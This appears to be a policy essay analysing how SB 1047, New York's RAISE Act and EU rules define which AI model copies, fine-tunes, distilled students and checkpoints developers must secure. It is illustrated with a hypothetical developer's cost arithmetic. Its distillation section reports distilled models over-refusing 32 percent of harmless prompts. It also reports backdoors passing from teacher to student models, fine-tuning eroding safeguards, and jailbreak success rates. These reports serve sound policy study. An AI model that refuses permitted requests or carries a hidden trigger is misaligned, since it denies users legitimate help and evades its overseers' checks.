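Developers were to estimate the costs themselves, using average cloud prices at the start of the work. From 2027 the state's Government Operations Agency could change the operation counts, but only the legislature could change the dollar amounts. The bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting the weights of a trained covered model or derivative "by exposing it to additional data".

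A developer had to have "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" in place before it started to train a covered model. These had to protect the model and "all covered model derivatives controlled by the developer" against unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification. They also had to be strong enough for the risks, including attacks by sophisticated groups.

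SB 1047's duty to protect the covered model is a better starting point for a licence than anything in the federal texts of the period. It required developers to have protections, whereas Biden's executive order required companies only to describe how they protected their weights. The duty applied before the first training step, so the sensible reading is that it also covered the checkpoints saved during training.

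The bill did not define "controlled", so it is unclear whether some copies count. Northgate would presumably control a copy on a cloud server that it rents. A copy running in a customer's own building, one of RAND's five environments, is harder to classify because the customer has the machine and Northgate may have only a contract. The June 5 text used the wider phrase "custody, control, or possession" for the developer's duty to shut models down, and a licence could use the same phrase.

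The privacy committee insisted that SB 1047 did not create a licensing system, and the bill's enforcement was much weaker than that of a licensing system. Each developer had to write a safety and security protocol and make compliance with it a condition for training, operating or possessing the model, but no official had to approve the protocol first. The attorney general could seek a fine for lax security only if the violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Otherwise, the remedy was a court order.

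### What $10 million buys

Whether the floor matters in practice depends on how much fine-tuning a developer can do for less than $10 million. Suppose a GPU, the kind of chip on which developers train most models, rents for $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second:

operations per GPU-hour = 4 × 10^14 × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10^18

operations per dollar = 1.44 × 10^18 ÷ 2 = 7.2 × 10^17

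At that rate, $10 million buys 7.2 × 10^24 operations. Reaching the bill's other fine-tuning limit, 3 × 10^25 operations, costs about $42 million.

These prices are assumptions, and fairly cautious ones. At these prices, 10^26 operations cost $139 million. Foley & Lardner put the cost at about $100 million, and thezvi cited a rough estimate of $70 million by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. At Clark's price, $10 million buys 1.4 × 10^25 operations, and 3 × 10^25 operations cost $21 million.

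Northgate's large model would have cost about $167 million to train at the $2 rate, so it passes both tests for a covered model. Northgate then makes five copies and keeps them all:

| Northgate's copy | Fine-tuning operations | Category on a literal reading | Must Northgate secure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | None | Derivative (part 1) | Yes |
| Copy given a web browser and other tools | None | Derivative (parts 2 and 4) | Yes |
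| Fine-tune costing $1 million | 7.2 × 10^23 | None | No |
| Fine-tune costing $20 million | 1.44 × 10^25 | Derivative (part 3) | Yes |
| Fine-tune costing $60 million | 4.32 × 10^25 | New covered model | Yes |

The exact copy is no longer exempt, as it would have been under the February version of the bill. The copy with tools falls under part 2 because the bill counted access to tools or data as a post-training modification, and under part 4 because the tools are software. The $60 million copy is itself a covered model, so Northgate would have needed its protections in place before starting that fine-tune.

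The $1 million copy fits none of the categories. It is not a new covered model, part 2 does not apply because Northgate fine-tuned it, and the fine-tuning cost too little for part 3. If an intruder had stolen it, Northgate would not have had to report the theft, because the bill's definition of a safety incident covered only the weights of covered models and their derivatives. The shutdown requirement likewise would not have applied to it.

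A million dollars also pays for a great deal of fine-tuning. If Northgate's model has a trillion parameters, the usual formula for training compute gives:

7.2 × 10^23 ÷ (6 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^11 tokens

That is 120 billion tokens. The 200,000 tokens in the committee's example would cost Northgate about $1.70. Most variants on a developer's research cluster would therefore fall below the floor, including any that staff had trained to ignore safety rules for testing. Those variants may be more useful to a criminal than the public model. By 2025, researchers had shown repeatedly that cheap fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards.

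Falling computing prices would have widened the gap. The third part of the definition covers fine-tunes that cost more than $10 million but use no more than 3 × 10^25 operations. At the assumed price, these fine-tunes cost between $10 million and $42 million. If the price of computing fell by about three-quarters, 3 × 10^25 operations would cost less than $10 million, and no fine-tune bought at market prices could meet both conditions. In *Guide to SB 1047* (August 2024), thezvi expected this to happen by January 2027. The state agency could have restored this range by raising the operations threshold, but it had no power to lower the $10 million minimum.

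### Readings that might close the gap

Supporters of the bill seem to have missed the gap in the definition. According to thezvi, the original developer remained responsible for any fine-tune costing less than $10 million. The anonymous *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* described a derivative only as a "copy of or modified version of a covered model". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) followed the text more closely and listed both conditions, at most 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million, but did not comment on what those conditions left out.

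The most likely explanation is a drafting error. A fine-tune had to use enough operations and cost enough money to become a covered model. One that failed either condition should have been a derivative. The drafters reversed the condition on operations, changing "equal to or greater than" to "not exceeding", but copied the condition on cost unchanged.

A court asked to fix this problem could have started with the first definition. Northgate's $1 million copy owes its abilities to a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations that cost $167 million. If all the training behind its weights counts, the copy was trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, so it is a covered model whether or not it meets the definition of a derivative. The AI Diffusion Rule had a technical note that counted training this way, but SB 1047 had none.

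The objection to this reading is that it makes much of the bill pointless. If the original model's training operations counted toward every fine-tuned copy, the legislature would not have needed a separate threshold for fine-tunes or a category of fine-tuned derivatives. Courts are reluctant to read a statute in a way that leaves whole clauses with no effect.

Read literally, however, the bill could leave a company's released product unprotected, which is hard to believe anyone intended. Its definition of fine-tuning is wide enough to include the ordinary post-training that turns a base model into a product. If Northgate spent $5 million on post-training, the model it sold to the public would be a copy fine-tuned for less than $10 million. That copy would fall outside both definitions, and only the base model in storage would need protection. But the bill told courts to construe it liberally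 "to effectuate its purposes", so a judge would probably have found some way to include the product. The same reasoning might then have included the research variants.

Part 4 covers copies combined with other software. Part 3 calls a fine-tuned model a "copy", so part 4 arguably also covers a fine-tuned model that Northgate runs with a filter, a search tool or a customer's application, whatever the fine-tuning cost. But a file of weights in storage, which is what a thief would steal, is not combined with anything. If the software that loads and runs a model counted, part 4 would cover every working copy, and the limits in part 3 would have no effect.

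Grammatically, "the cost of which" could also describe the ceiling of 3 × 10^25 operations rather than the fine-tune itself. Part 3 would then cover every fine-tune below the ceiling as long as that many operations cost more than $10 million. At 2024 prices, that would include the $1 million copy. Oddly, though, part 3 would stop covering any fine-tune once 3 × 10^25 operations cost less than $10 million.

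In a licence dispute, Northgate and the regulator would both have had reasonable arguments, and neither could have been sure who was right until a court ruled. That uncertainty would have made it harder for a company to decide how to store its research models.

### The outside fine-tuner

The open-source community had good reason to want a floor. Suppose Harrow, the hypothetical company that builds on open-weight models, downloaded a covered model and spent $5 million fine-tuning it. Under the July text it had no duties, because $5 million bought far fewer than 3 × 10^25 operations. But the July text also let a state body change that number from 2027, and computing was getting cheaper. Harrow could have planned a project in 2026 and become a regulated frontier developer a year later.

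The floor removed that worry. Calvin stressed that no agency could change it, so projects below it would never create obligations. At the assumed 2024 price, the floor exempted nobody at first, because anyone reaching 3 × 10^25 operations was already spending about $42 million. It would protect smaller projects later if computing became cheaper or regulators became stricter.

Calvin described a related fix for open models. If Harrow downloaded a model that others had already fine-tuned by an undisclosed amount, it could not tell how close the total was to the threshold. The August amendments made clear that only Harrow's own fine-tuning counted towards its threshold. Calvin expected ordinary legal principles to stop companies from splitting one large fine-tuning job to stay below it.

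More broadly, the sponsors told critics that the bill concerned very few companies. Wiener said, according to Fortune, that it applied only to those spending more than $100 million on training or $10 million on fine-tuning, which would exempt most smaller startups. The privacy committee had already told open-source developers that the models they downloaded would not contain a kill switch.

This left open the argument about companies that publish weights. Before release, they still had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives would cause a catastrophe, but outsiders can fine-tune a published model however they like. Some critics wanted the original developer's responsibility to end once anyone else changed the model. In thezvi's view, that amounted to having no rules for open models, because safety measures in published weights are trivial to undo. But the critics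 seem to have had a point too, since the committee worried that nobody could guarantee a model would stay safe after others fine-tuned it extensively.

Both sides were arguing about who should be responsible for a model after it leaves the developer's control. A threshold is a sensible way to divide that responsibility, and the more work an outsider does on the model, the stronger the case for shifting responsibility to them. The security duty doesn't raise this question, because it covers only copies that the developer controls. Only Northgate could secure the $1 million copy, because it made the copy, stores it and decides who can open it.

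The definition of what Northgate had to secure therefore should not have included the floor. Removing it would have put no new duties on Harrow, because the duties fell on developers, and the bill defined a developer as someone who trains a covered model from scratch or fine-tunes one beyond the thresholds for both computing and cost. Harrow would have stayed below those thresholds however the bill defined a derivative. Part 3 could have covered any fine-tuned copy that was not itself a covered model.

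A narrower definition of a derivative might have appealed to companies that publish weights, since it arguably reduced what they had to consider before release. Calvin did not give that as a reason for the floor. If the legislature had wanted that reduction, it could have limited the release duty without changing the security duty.

The bill required only "reasonable" protections that suited the risk, so Northgate would not have had to guard every one of its thousands of cheap variants like its flagship. A small variant with the original's full abilities would need strong protection, and one that staff had deliberately weakened for an experiment might need less. Neither judgement depends on what the fine-tuning cost. Even a complete list of copies would have left out Northgate's distilled student, because it has its own weights and is not a copy.

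### The veto

The Assembly passed the final bill by 48 votes to 16 on August 28, and the Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 to 9. Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Senator Scott Wiener called the veto a setback for "oversight of massive corporations" in his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*.

According to Foley & Lardner's summary, Newsom's main objection was to which models the bill covered. He argued in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill applied regardless of whether a model operated in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and that it imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large system.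 A year later he nevertheless signed SB 53, which used the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

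## Distilled models and New York's RAISE Act, 2025 to March 2026

SB 1047's list of copies left out distilled models. In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, with a clause that counted some distilled models as frontier models in their own right. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it, and the version she signed in March 2026 dropped the clause before it took effect.

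### Three ways to train a student

A language model writes one token at a time. Before each one, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The capital of France is", a good model gives "Paris" a high probability and nearly every other token a very low one.

In the classic form of distillation, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. Both models read the same text. At each position, the training software compares the teacher's probability for every possible next token, q(v), with the student's, p(v):

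loss = sum over all tokens v of q(v) × log(q(v) ÷ p(v))

The loss is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and grows as they diverge. Suppose there are only three possible tokens. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.235 − 0.081 − 0.069, or about 0.085. The software adjusts the student's weights to reduce that number and moves on to the next token. The probabilities contain more information than the text alone, because they show which other tokens were almost as likely. A developer can read them from its own model, but companies rarely give customers the full list.

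The student can also learn from the teacher's written answers. The teacher answers a large set of questions, and the student trains on the text as it would on any other data:

loss = −log p(the next token in the teacher's answer)

This is ordinary fine-tuning, and it requires nothing from the teacher except text.

In a third method, on-policy distillation, the student writes and the teacher only grades. *Escaping the KL Agreement Trap in On-Policy Distillation* gives the standard loss, in which the 2026 paper swaps the two models' places in the first formula:

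loss = sum over all tokens v of p(v) × log(p(v) ÷ q(v))

The teacher grades every token, whereas reinforcement learning often gives one grade for a whole answer. The student also practises on its own text, including its mistakes. In *Muted Distillation* (2026), the student never sees an answer the teacher wrote, and the grade for each token is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the grade is +0.69 and training makes the token more likely. If the probabilities are 0.2 from the student and 0.01 from the teacher, the grade is −3.0.

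### The DeepSeek-R1 students

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, and six distilled models. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek made the six by fine-tuning open-weight models from the Qwen and Llama families on 804,745 examples. About 600,000 were worked solutions to problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic. To produce these, DeepSeek had an unfinished checkpoint of R1 attempt each problem several times and kept only the correct answers. The rest covered writing, factual questions and similar tasks, and some of them came from data DeepSeek had prepared for V3, the model it built R1 on.

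The examples averaged 5,355 tokens, so one pass covered about 4.3 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained each student model on two or three passes, with no reinforcement learning. It then tested the models on AIME 2024 (a mathematics competition for strong high-school students), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming contest problems). The scores are percentages of questions answered correctly on a single try.

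| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, 8 billion | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student, 70 billion | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| 32 billion, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
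| R1, the teacher (671 billion) | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o, May 2024 | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The 32-billion-parameter student reached 91 percent of its teacher's score in mathematics and 87 percent on the other two tests, with less than a twentieth of the parameters. For the reinforcement learning row, DeepSeek trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model for more than 10,000 steps without a teacher, and it scored well below the student on all three tests.

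The students were built on Qwen and Llama models, which had already learned language, mathematics and programming in pretraining. Adding R1's reasoning to them was cheap. Under the assumptions used earlier for SB 1047 ($2 per GPU-hour and 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second), training the 70-billion-parameter student cost between $5,000 and $7,500. DeepSeek put the cost of the training that turned V3 into R1 at $294,000, including experiments with a preliminary version.

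R1's release also brought accusations of copying against DeepSeek. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled OpenAI's models, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*. That dispute concerns copying by outsiders, while DeepSeek's own student models are the relevant example for a duty to secure one's own models, because they show what a company can do with a teacher model it owns.

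### What else a student inherits

A student model can pick up its teacher's attitudes along with its skills, though not reliably. *Imprinting* (2026) tested this by making harm-avoiding and harm-accepting versions of two teachers and distilling each into several students. With a Qwen teacher, all the students improved on a broad knowledge test, and those taught by the harm-accepting version avoided harm significantly less than those taught by the unmodified teacher. The effect was weaker with a Mistral teacher, and one student model, Granite, behaved much the same whichever version had taught it.

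What a student model inherits also depends on how the developer distils it. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) reports on teacher models with a planted backdoor, a hidden trigger that made them refuse almost any request. Students trained on text the teachers generated inherited little of this behaviour, while students trained on the teachers' output probabilities could inherit much more. Students still acquired the teachers' broad abilities from generated text, even when it was only strings of numbers.

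Distillation can also damage a student model's existing safety training. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that distilling on harmless tasks made student models more useful but also more likely to comply with harmful requests. The experiments used a lightweight form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed, so the size of the effect may differ when all the weights are trained.

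The results in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) are more mixed. Distilled reasoning models produced more stereotypes than ordinary instruction-trained models and refused 32 percent of harmless prompts about ethics, compared with 0.5 percent for the ordinary models. But the distilled models leaked private information in only about half of one set of attacks, while the ordinary models leaked it almost every time.

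A thief who steals a student model therefore probably gets most of the teacher's skill in whatever the student trained on and an unpredictable share of the teacher's safety behaviour, but not the developer's external filters. DeepSeek found that R1 gave unsafe answers to 86 percent of prompts designed to defeat its safety training, and that an external filter cut this to 4 percent.

### The June 2025 definition

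The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a frontier model as either of two things:

- a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a compute cost above $100 million
- a model "produced by applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model" that meets that description, if the distilled model's own compute cost "exceeds five million dollars"

Knowledge distillation meant "any supervised learning technique" that uses a larger AI model or its output "to train a smaller artificial intelligence model with similar or equivalent capabilities". Compute cost meant what the computing "used in the final training run of a model" would cost at average US cloud prices when training began.

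The law applied to large developers, meaning companies that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing to train such models. Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to adopt a written protocol describing reasonable cybersecurity protections for the frontier models it controlled. It also had to report the theft of a frontier model's weights if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

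Northgate, the hypothetical company from earlier sections, was already a large developer because it had trained a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The distillation clause mattered to Northgate only because it defined what the company had to protect. The clause limited that protection in five ways, most of which would have been easy to avoid.

### Testing the limits

The word "supervised" covers a student that learns from the teacher's probabilities or written answers, because the teacher supplies a target to imitate. It may not cover a student that the teacher only grades. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) treats the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning, which engineers usually contrast with supervised learning. *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (2026) instead puts the comparison between student and teacher directly into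 an ordinary loss. A regulator could reply that the teacher supplies target probabilities either way. Still, Northgate might have put a student outside the law's coverage by changing how its engineers wrote the update.

Deleting "supervised" would mostly solve this, but it would also broaden the clause. DeepSeek, for example, used V3 to judge some of R1's training answers against reference solutions. Few people would call a model distilled just because a larger model had graded its answers, so a drafter would need to require that the teacher's judgments pass on a substantial part of its abilities.

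The requirement that the student be "smaller" excludes a student the same size as its teacher and a next-generation model that learns from its predecessor. The act did not define size. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token. DeepSeek's largest student has 70 billion and uses them all. It is therefore about a tenth of R1's size by total parameters but nearly twice R1's size by active parameters.

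"Similar or equivalent capabilities" is the vaguest of the limits. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student probably qualifies. Its smallest student, which can run on a laptop, is harder to classify because it beat GPT-4o at competition mathematics but scored barely a third of its teacher's result. A specialised student would be harder still. If Northgate distilled only its large model's hacking skills, the student might equal the teacher at breaking into networks and be useless at everything else. The text gives no way to decide whether that counts as similar.

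The teacher also had to qualify through its own training operations and cost, so a student of a distilled model fell outside the clause. Northgate could have distilled its large model into a medium one, and the medium one into a small one. The small one would then have had no qualifying teacher unless a court traced it back to the large model. Distilling from a checkpoint would have been even simpler. DeepSeek's reasoning examples came from an unfinished version of R1, and a checkpoint that Northgate saved before its run reached 10^26 operations would arguably not have been a frontier model.

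The clause also would not have covered the models distilled from DeepSeek's R1, which had drawn wide attention to distillation. DeepSeek reported pretraining V3, the base model for R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens. With 37 billion active parameters, that comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly one-thirtieth of the compute the clause required of a teacher model.

### What $5 million buys

The cost floor would have excluded more student models than any other limit. Suppose Northgate downloads an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters and fine-tunes it on 5 billion tokens of answers from its own large model, much as DeepSeek did.

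1. The training takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^9), or 2.1 × 10^21 operations.
2. At 1.44 × 10^18 useful operations per GPU-hour, the job takes about 1,460 GPU-hours.
3. At $2 an hour, it costs about $2,900.

The floor is about 1,700 times higher. To reach it, Northgate would have to train this student on 8.6 trillion tokens, more than half the number DeepSeek used to pretrain V3.

The student's "final training run" more naturally means the fine-tuning alone, because someone else paid for the base model's pretraining and finished it before Northgate began. Including the pretraining would put the student over the floor if that run used 15 trillion tokens, since it would then have cost about $8.8 million at the same prices.

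The student model that Northgate keeps on its office server would also have fallen below the act's threshold. It has 30 billion parameters, and training it on 5 trillion tokens took 9 × 10^23 operations and cost $1.25 million. Generating those tokens with a trillion-parameter teacher, at roughly 2 operations per parameter per token, would take about 10^25 operations and cost about $14 million. That $14 million would have been excluded because only the final training run counted under the act.

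The commentator thezvi reached a similar conclusion in *RTFB the RAISE Act*, his June 2025 reading of the bill. He asked OpenAI's o3-pro how many existing models would meet the distillation clause, and it answered that probably none would, except possibly Anthropic's Claude Haiku. A chatbot's estimate is weak evidence, but the arithmetic also supports this conclusion.

The New York State Senate's earlier print of the bill was better for security because it set no minimum cost for a distilled frontier model. The $5 million figure appeared in the definition of a large developer, which had to have trained at least one frontier model costing more than that and spent $100 million on frontier models in total. Northgate would have met those tests with its large model, and that version would have covered all its sufficiently capable student models, including the $2,900 one.

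The act attached testing and record-keeping duties to every frontier model a company deployed. Moving the floor into the definition of a frontier model spared companies from doing all that work for each cheap student model. Small outsiders did not need the floor to protect them. One commenter on thezvi's post worried about a hedge fund whose intern spends a few hundred dollars distilling a very large open model, but neither version of the act would have regulated the fund unless it had also spent $100 million training frontier models. As in SB 1047, the drafters used one definition for several duties, and a limit that made sense for testing weakened the security duty.

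### How the clause disappeared

Issie Lapowsky (2025) reported in Transformer, an AI news publication, that the legislature had included the distillation clause so that a company like DeepSeek would still be subject to New York's rules. In December 2025 she reported that Hochul wanted to replace the whole bill with the text of SB 53, California's transparency law, with few changes. SB 53 had no distillation clause, so the replacement would remove New York's. One of Lapowsky's sources said that this "let China off the hook."

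The old clause covered less than that complaint suggests. DeepSeek estimated that the final training run of V3 cost about $5.6 million. If V3 was a distilled copy of a qualifying American model, it would have cleared the $5 million floor, which may have been set with V3 in mind. But DeepSeek would not have become a large developer until it had spent more than $100 million on frontier models, and even ten models at V3's cost would have fallen short.

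Hochul never gave a public reason for dropping the distillation clause in particular. Her signing memo complained that the bill imposed broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The same firm's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes a longer passage, which describes the agreement with legislators as a set of clarifications about published safety frameworks and incident reports. The criticism is fair for the phrase "similar or equivalent capabilities", but the quoted parts of the memo don't apply it to that phrase. Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the Assembly, blamed the rewrite on pressure from large technology companies, according to Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure*.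 The simplest explanation is that Hochul wanted New York's law to match California's, and the distillation clause was one of the differences.

She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and they take effect on January 1, 2027. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that they removed the distillation clause and the $100 million cost test from the definition of a frontier model. The amending bill, which the New York State Assembly (2026) published in January, defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The count includes the original training run and any "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model.

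A distilled model is covered if its own training passes 10^26 operations, which would be an enormous student by current standards. It is probably also covered if the developer makes it by cutting down a large model. Suppose Northgate removes half the layers from its large model and retrains the rest on the full model's outputs. This modifies an earlier model, so the original 1.2 × 10^26 operations count. Those operations would not count if Northgate trained a student of the same size from scratch, even though the two students might be equally capable and equally attractive to a thief.

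The amended text does not mention computing used for a teacher model. Its list of what the count "shall include" may not be complete, and the state's Department of Financial Services can write regulations, so the department could try to add the computing used to generate a student's training data. It would have a harder time adding the teacher's own training, because people would not ordinarily describe the student as a model "trained using" those operations. Until the department does either, Northgate's student is not a frontier model under the act, and its parameters do not meet the act's definition of "model weights."

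### Other ways to count a student

Google had already written a broader definition in its 2024 terms of use for Gemma, a family of open-weight models. The terms let people build on the models under conditions that also applied to "Model Derivatives". These included any model made by transferring patterns from Gemma's weights, parameters, operations or output to make the new model "perform similarly to Gemma". The terms expressly mentioned training on synthetic data generated by Gemma.

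The Gemma definition has no size limit or cost floor, and it applies whether or not the learning is supervised. It keeps a version of New York's vaguest limit, since someone has to decide what "similarly" means. It is also part of a contract, which binds only those who accept it. Someone who finds Gemma's answers on a public website and trains on them may never have agreed to the terms. A security licence would not have that problem, because the developer holds the licence and knows which of its own models it used as teachers.

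The European Union's AI Act instead uses a computing threshold, presuming that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Recital 111 counts pretraining, fine-tuning and synthetic data generation toward that total, and the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines also count synthetic data generation. The recital refers to activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model", so it probably covers the computation a teacher model uses to grade outputs as well as to generate training data. It does not mention the computation used to train the teacher model.

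The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 did add the teacher's training, if unpublished data from one teacher made up more than a tenth of the student's training. The approaches treat Northgate's two students very differently:

| Test | 30 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 5 trillion teacher tokens | 70 billion parameters, open-weight base fine-tuned on 5 billion teacher tokens |
|---|---|---|
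| RAISE Act, June 2025 | Not covered: $1.25 million | Not covered: about $2,900 |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Not covered: 9 × 10^23 operations | Not covered: 6.3 × 10^24, including the base |
| EU count, 10^25 threshold | Covered: 1.09 × 10^25 | Not covered: 6.3 × 10^24 |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Covered: more than 1.2 × 10^26 | Not covered: teacher data is 0.03 percent of training |
| Gemma-style definition | Covered if it performs similarly | Covered if it performs similarly |

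The second student matters most because it follows DeepSeek's method. Every test based on computing or cost misses it. Even the Diffusion Rule, the strictest of them, would not have covered it, because the fine-tuning takes very little computing compared with the pretraining that someone else did on the base model. Counting synthetic data helps cover students that train on trillions of tokens, but it does almost nothing to cover one fine-tuned briefly on very good answers.

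### Capability or ancestry

Perhaps a law should protect models according to what they can do, regardless of where they came from. A thief who wants help with a cyberattack has no reason to care whether the stolen model learned from a teacher model, reinforcement learning or textbooks. A rule based on origin would protect a weak model distilled from a powerful one, but not an equally powerful model trained without a teacher. Newsom made a related point when he vetoed SB 1047. The EU's act partly follows this approach, since the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities even when it falls below the compute threshold.

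Capability is hard to measure, and a developer can test a model only after training it, by which time somebody could have copied it. The score also depends on how hard the testers try. DeepSeek's smallest student solved 28.9 percent of the AIME problems on a single try, but 52.7 percent when DeepSeek took the most common of 64 answers to each problem. A developer that would rather not guard a model has an incentive to use the lower figure. If a student costs $3,000 to make, testing every student for dangerous abilities would also cost far more than making one.

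Ancestry is much easier to establish, because Northgate's own records show from the first day of training which model wrote or graded the training data. These records may also reveal a risk that tests miss. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* found that a student model can inherit a backdoor from its teacher, and an ordinary test will not detect the backdoor unless it happens to include the trigger.

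A security condition would work better if it started with a model's ancestry and used capability as the reason to relax the rule. A covered developer could have to secure any model that learns substantially from a protected model's probabilities, answers or grades, whatever the student's size or cost. If tests later showed that the student lacked the abilities that made its teacher worth protecting, the developer could move it to ordinary storage. Capable models with no protected teacher would need a separate capability test.

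This would make testing the responsibility of the company that wants to relax its security, and a company that did not want to test could leave the student where it was. The burden would be modest in most cases, because students start out on the same research cluster as their teachers. It would be greater for students that the company wants to run on phones or in customers' offices, where strong protection is difficult. Companies often make small models for these uses.

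## Checkpoints and unreleased models in European and state rules, July 2025 to 2026

A developer saves many checkpoints before it has a finished model, and it may keep some finished models for its own use. SB 1047 would have required protections before training began. Later European Union rules require developers to protect a model from the start of its main training run, but that duty is clear only for models they put on the market. Later rules in California, New York and Illinois refer to "unreleased model weights", which covers models a company never sells but may leave out a checkpoint until the training run passes 10^26 operations.

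### A duty that starts with pretraining

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the models and their physical infrastructure. Models with systemic risk are generally those above the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. The article does not mention weights, checkpoints or code.

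According to the European Commission's *Recital 115*, protection should last "along the entire model lifecycle", and securing "model weights, algorithms, servers, and data sets" could help to provide it. Recitals, which form a law's explanatory preamble, guide interpretation but create no duties of their own. This one also treats securing algorithms and data sets as a possible way to protect the model, so it is a weak basis for ordering a company to guard a data recipe.

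The European Commission (2025) explained in its July 2025 guidelines that a model's "lifecycle" begins with the large pretraining run, and that whatever the provider does to the model afterward belongs to the same model. A checkpoint is therefore a stage of a model and has no compute count of its own. The Commission noted that distillation, merging and quantisation (storing weights less precisely to save space) make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, so it read "model" broadly.

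This reading protects all the checkpoints of Northgate, the hypothetical developer from earlier sections. It arguably also protects Northgate's distilled student, even if training the student took little compute, because Northgate developed it from the large model. It is less clear whether the reading protects the student that Northgate built on someone else's open-weight base, since that base had its own pretraining run.

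The Commission also expects providers to estimate their compute before the training run starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, they must notify the Commission within two weeks, so a regulator could know about a model before its first checkpoint exists. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means.

The act's definition of a general-purpose model could undo some of this. It excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The guidelines quote the exclusion but do not explain how it fits with a lifecycle that begins in pretraining. They do count a model as on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a service it sells, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A model that Northgate used only to help its own researchers design the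 next one would not clearly fit either description, so the security duty might never apply to it, even if it were Northgate's most capable model.

### The Code of Practice

Providers can show that they comply with the act by following a voluntary Code of Practice, whose final version also appeared in July 2025. The duties applied from August 2, 2025, and enforcement was due to begin a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

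The Code's security commitment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers the whole lifecycle. An appendix lists measures for "unreleased model parameters":

- a register of every device and location that holds a copy
- encryption in storage and in transit, with decryption only into temporary memory
- alerts when someone copies parameters to a device that the company does not manage
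- limits on how many people can reach the parameters directly, and background checks for those who might

Signatories may substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives. The register is the most useful item for checkpoints and internal variants, because a company cannot protect copies it has lost track of, and RAND's list of attacks included finding an extra copy in a less secure place.

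The Code also treats a model as unreleased, and keeps it protected, "until its parameters are made publicly available for download or securely deleted". This covers a model that customers can reach only through an API and a retired model on a backup drive.

However, a model is exempt if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one downloadable model. As with the AI Diffusion Rule's similar exception, a model that is weaker overall may be stronger at one dangerous task. The Code does not explain how to compare two models. A cautious provider would claim the exemption only if the downloadable model were at least as good at everything that made the provider's model risky.

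The exemption is hard to apply to checkpoints because a model is usually worse than the best open model early in training but may overtake it partway through. The provider would have to test for when that happens or protect every checkpoint from the start. An early checkpoint is of little use to someone who only wants to run it, but a thief with enough chips could finish the training. The Code directs signatories to consider a model's "expected capabilities" when they choose which attackers to defend against, but it doesn't repeat those words in the exemption.

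Signatories may also add security measures in stages as a model becomes more capable. This seems a better way to save effort on early checkpoints than exempting them, since a provider can plan the stages before training begins.

### Someone else's model

The Commission treats a company that modifies another provider's model as a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) stresses that this threshold never applies to the original provider.

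The guidelines therefore cover a developer's own cheap fine-tunes, which SB 1047, read literally, leaves out. If Northgate spends $1 million fine-tuning its own model, the result is still Northgate's model under the guidelines.

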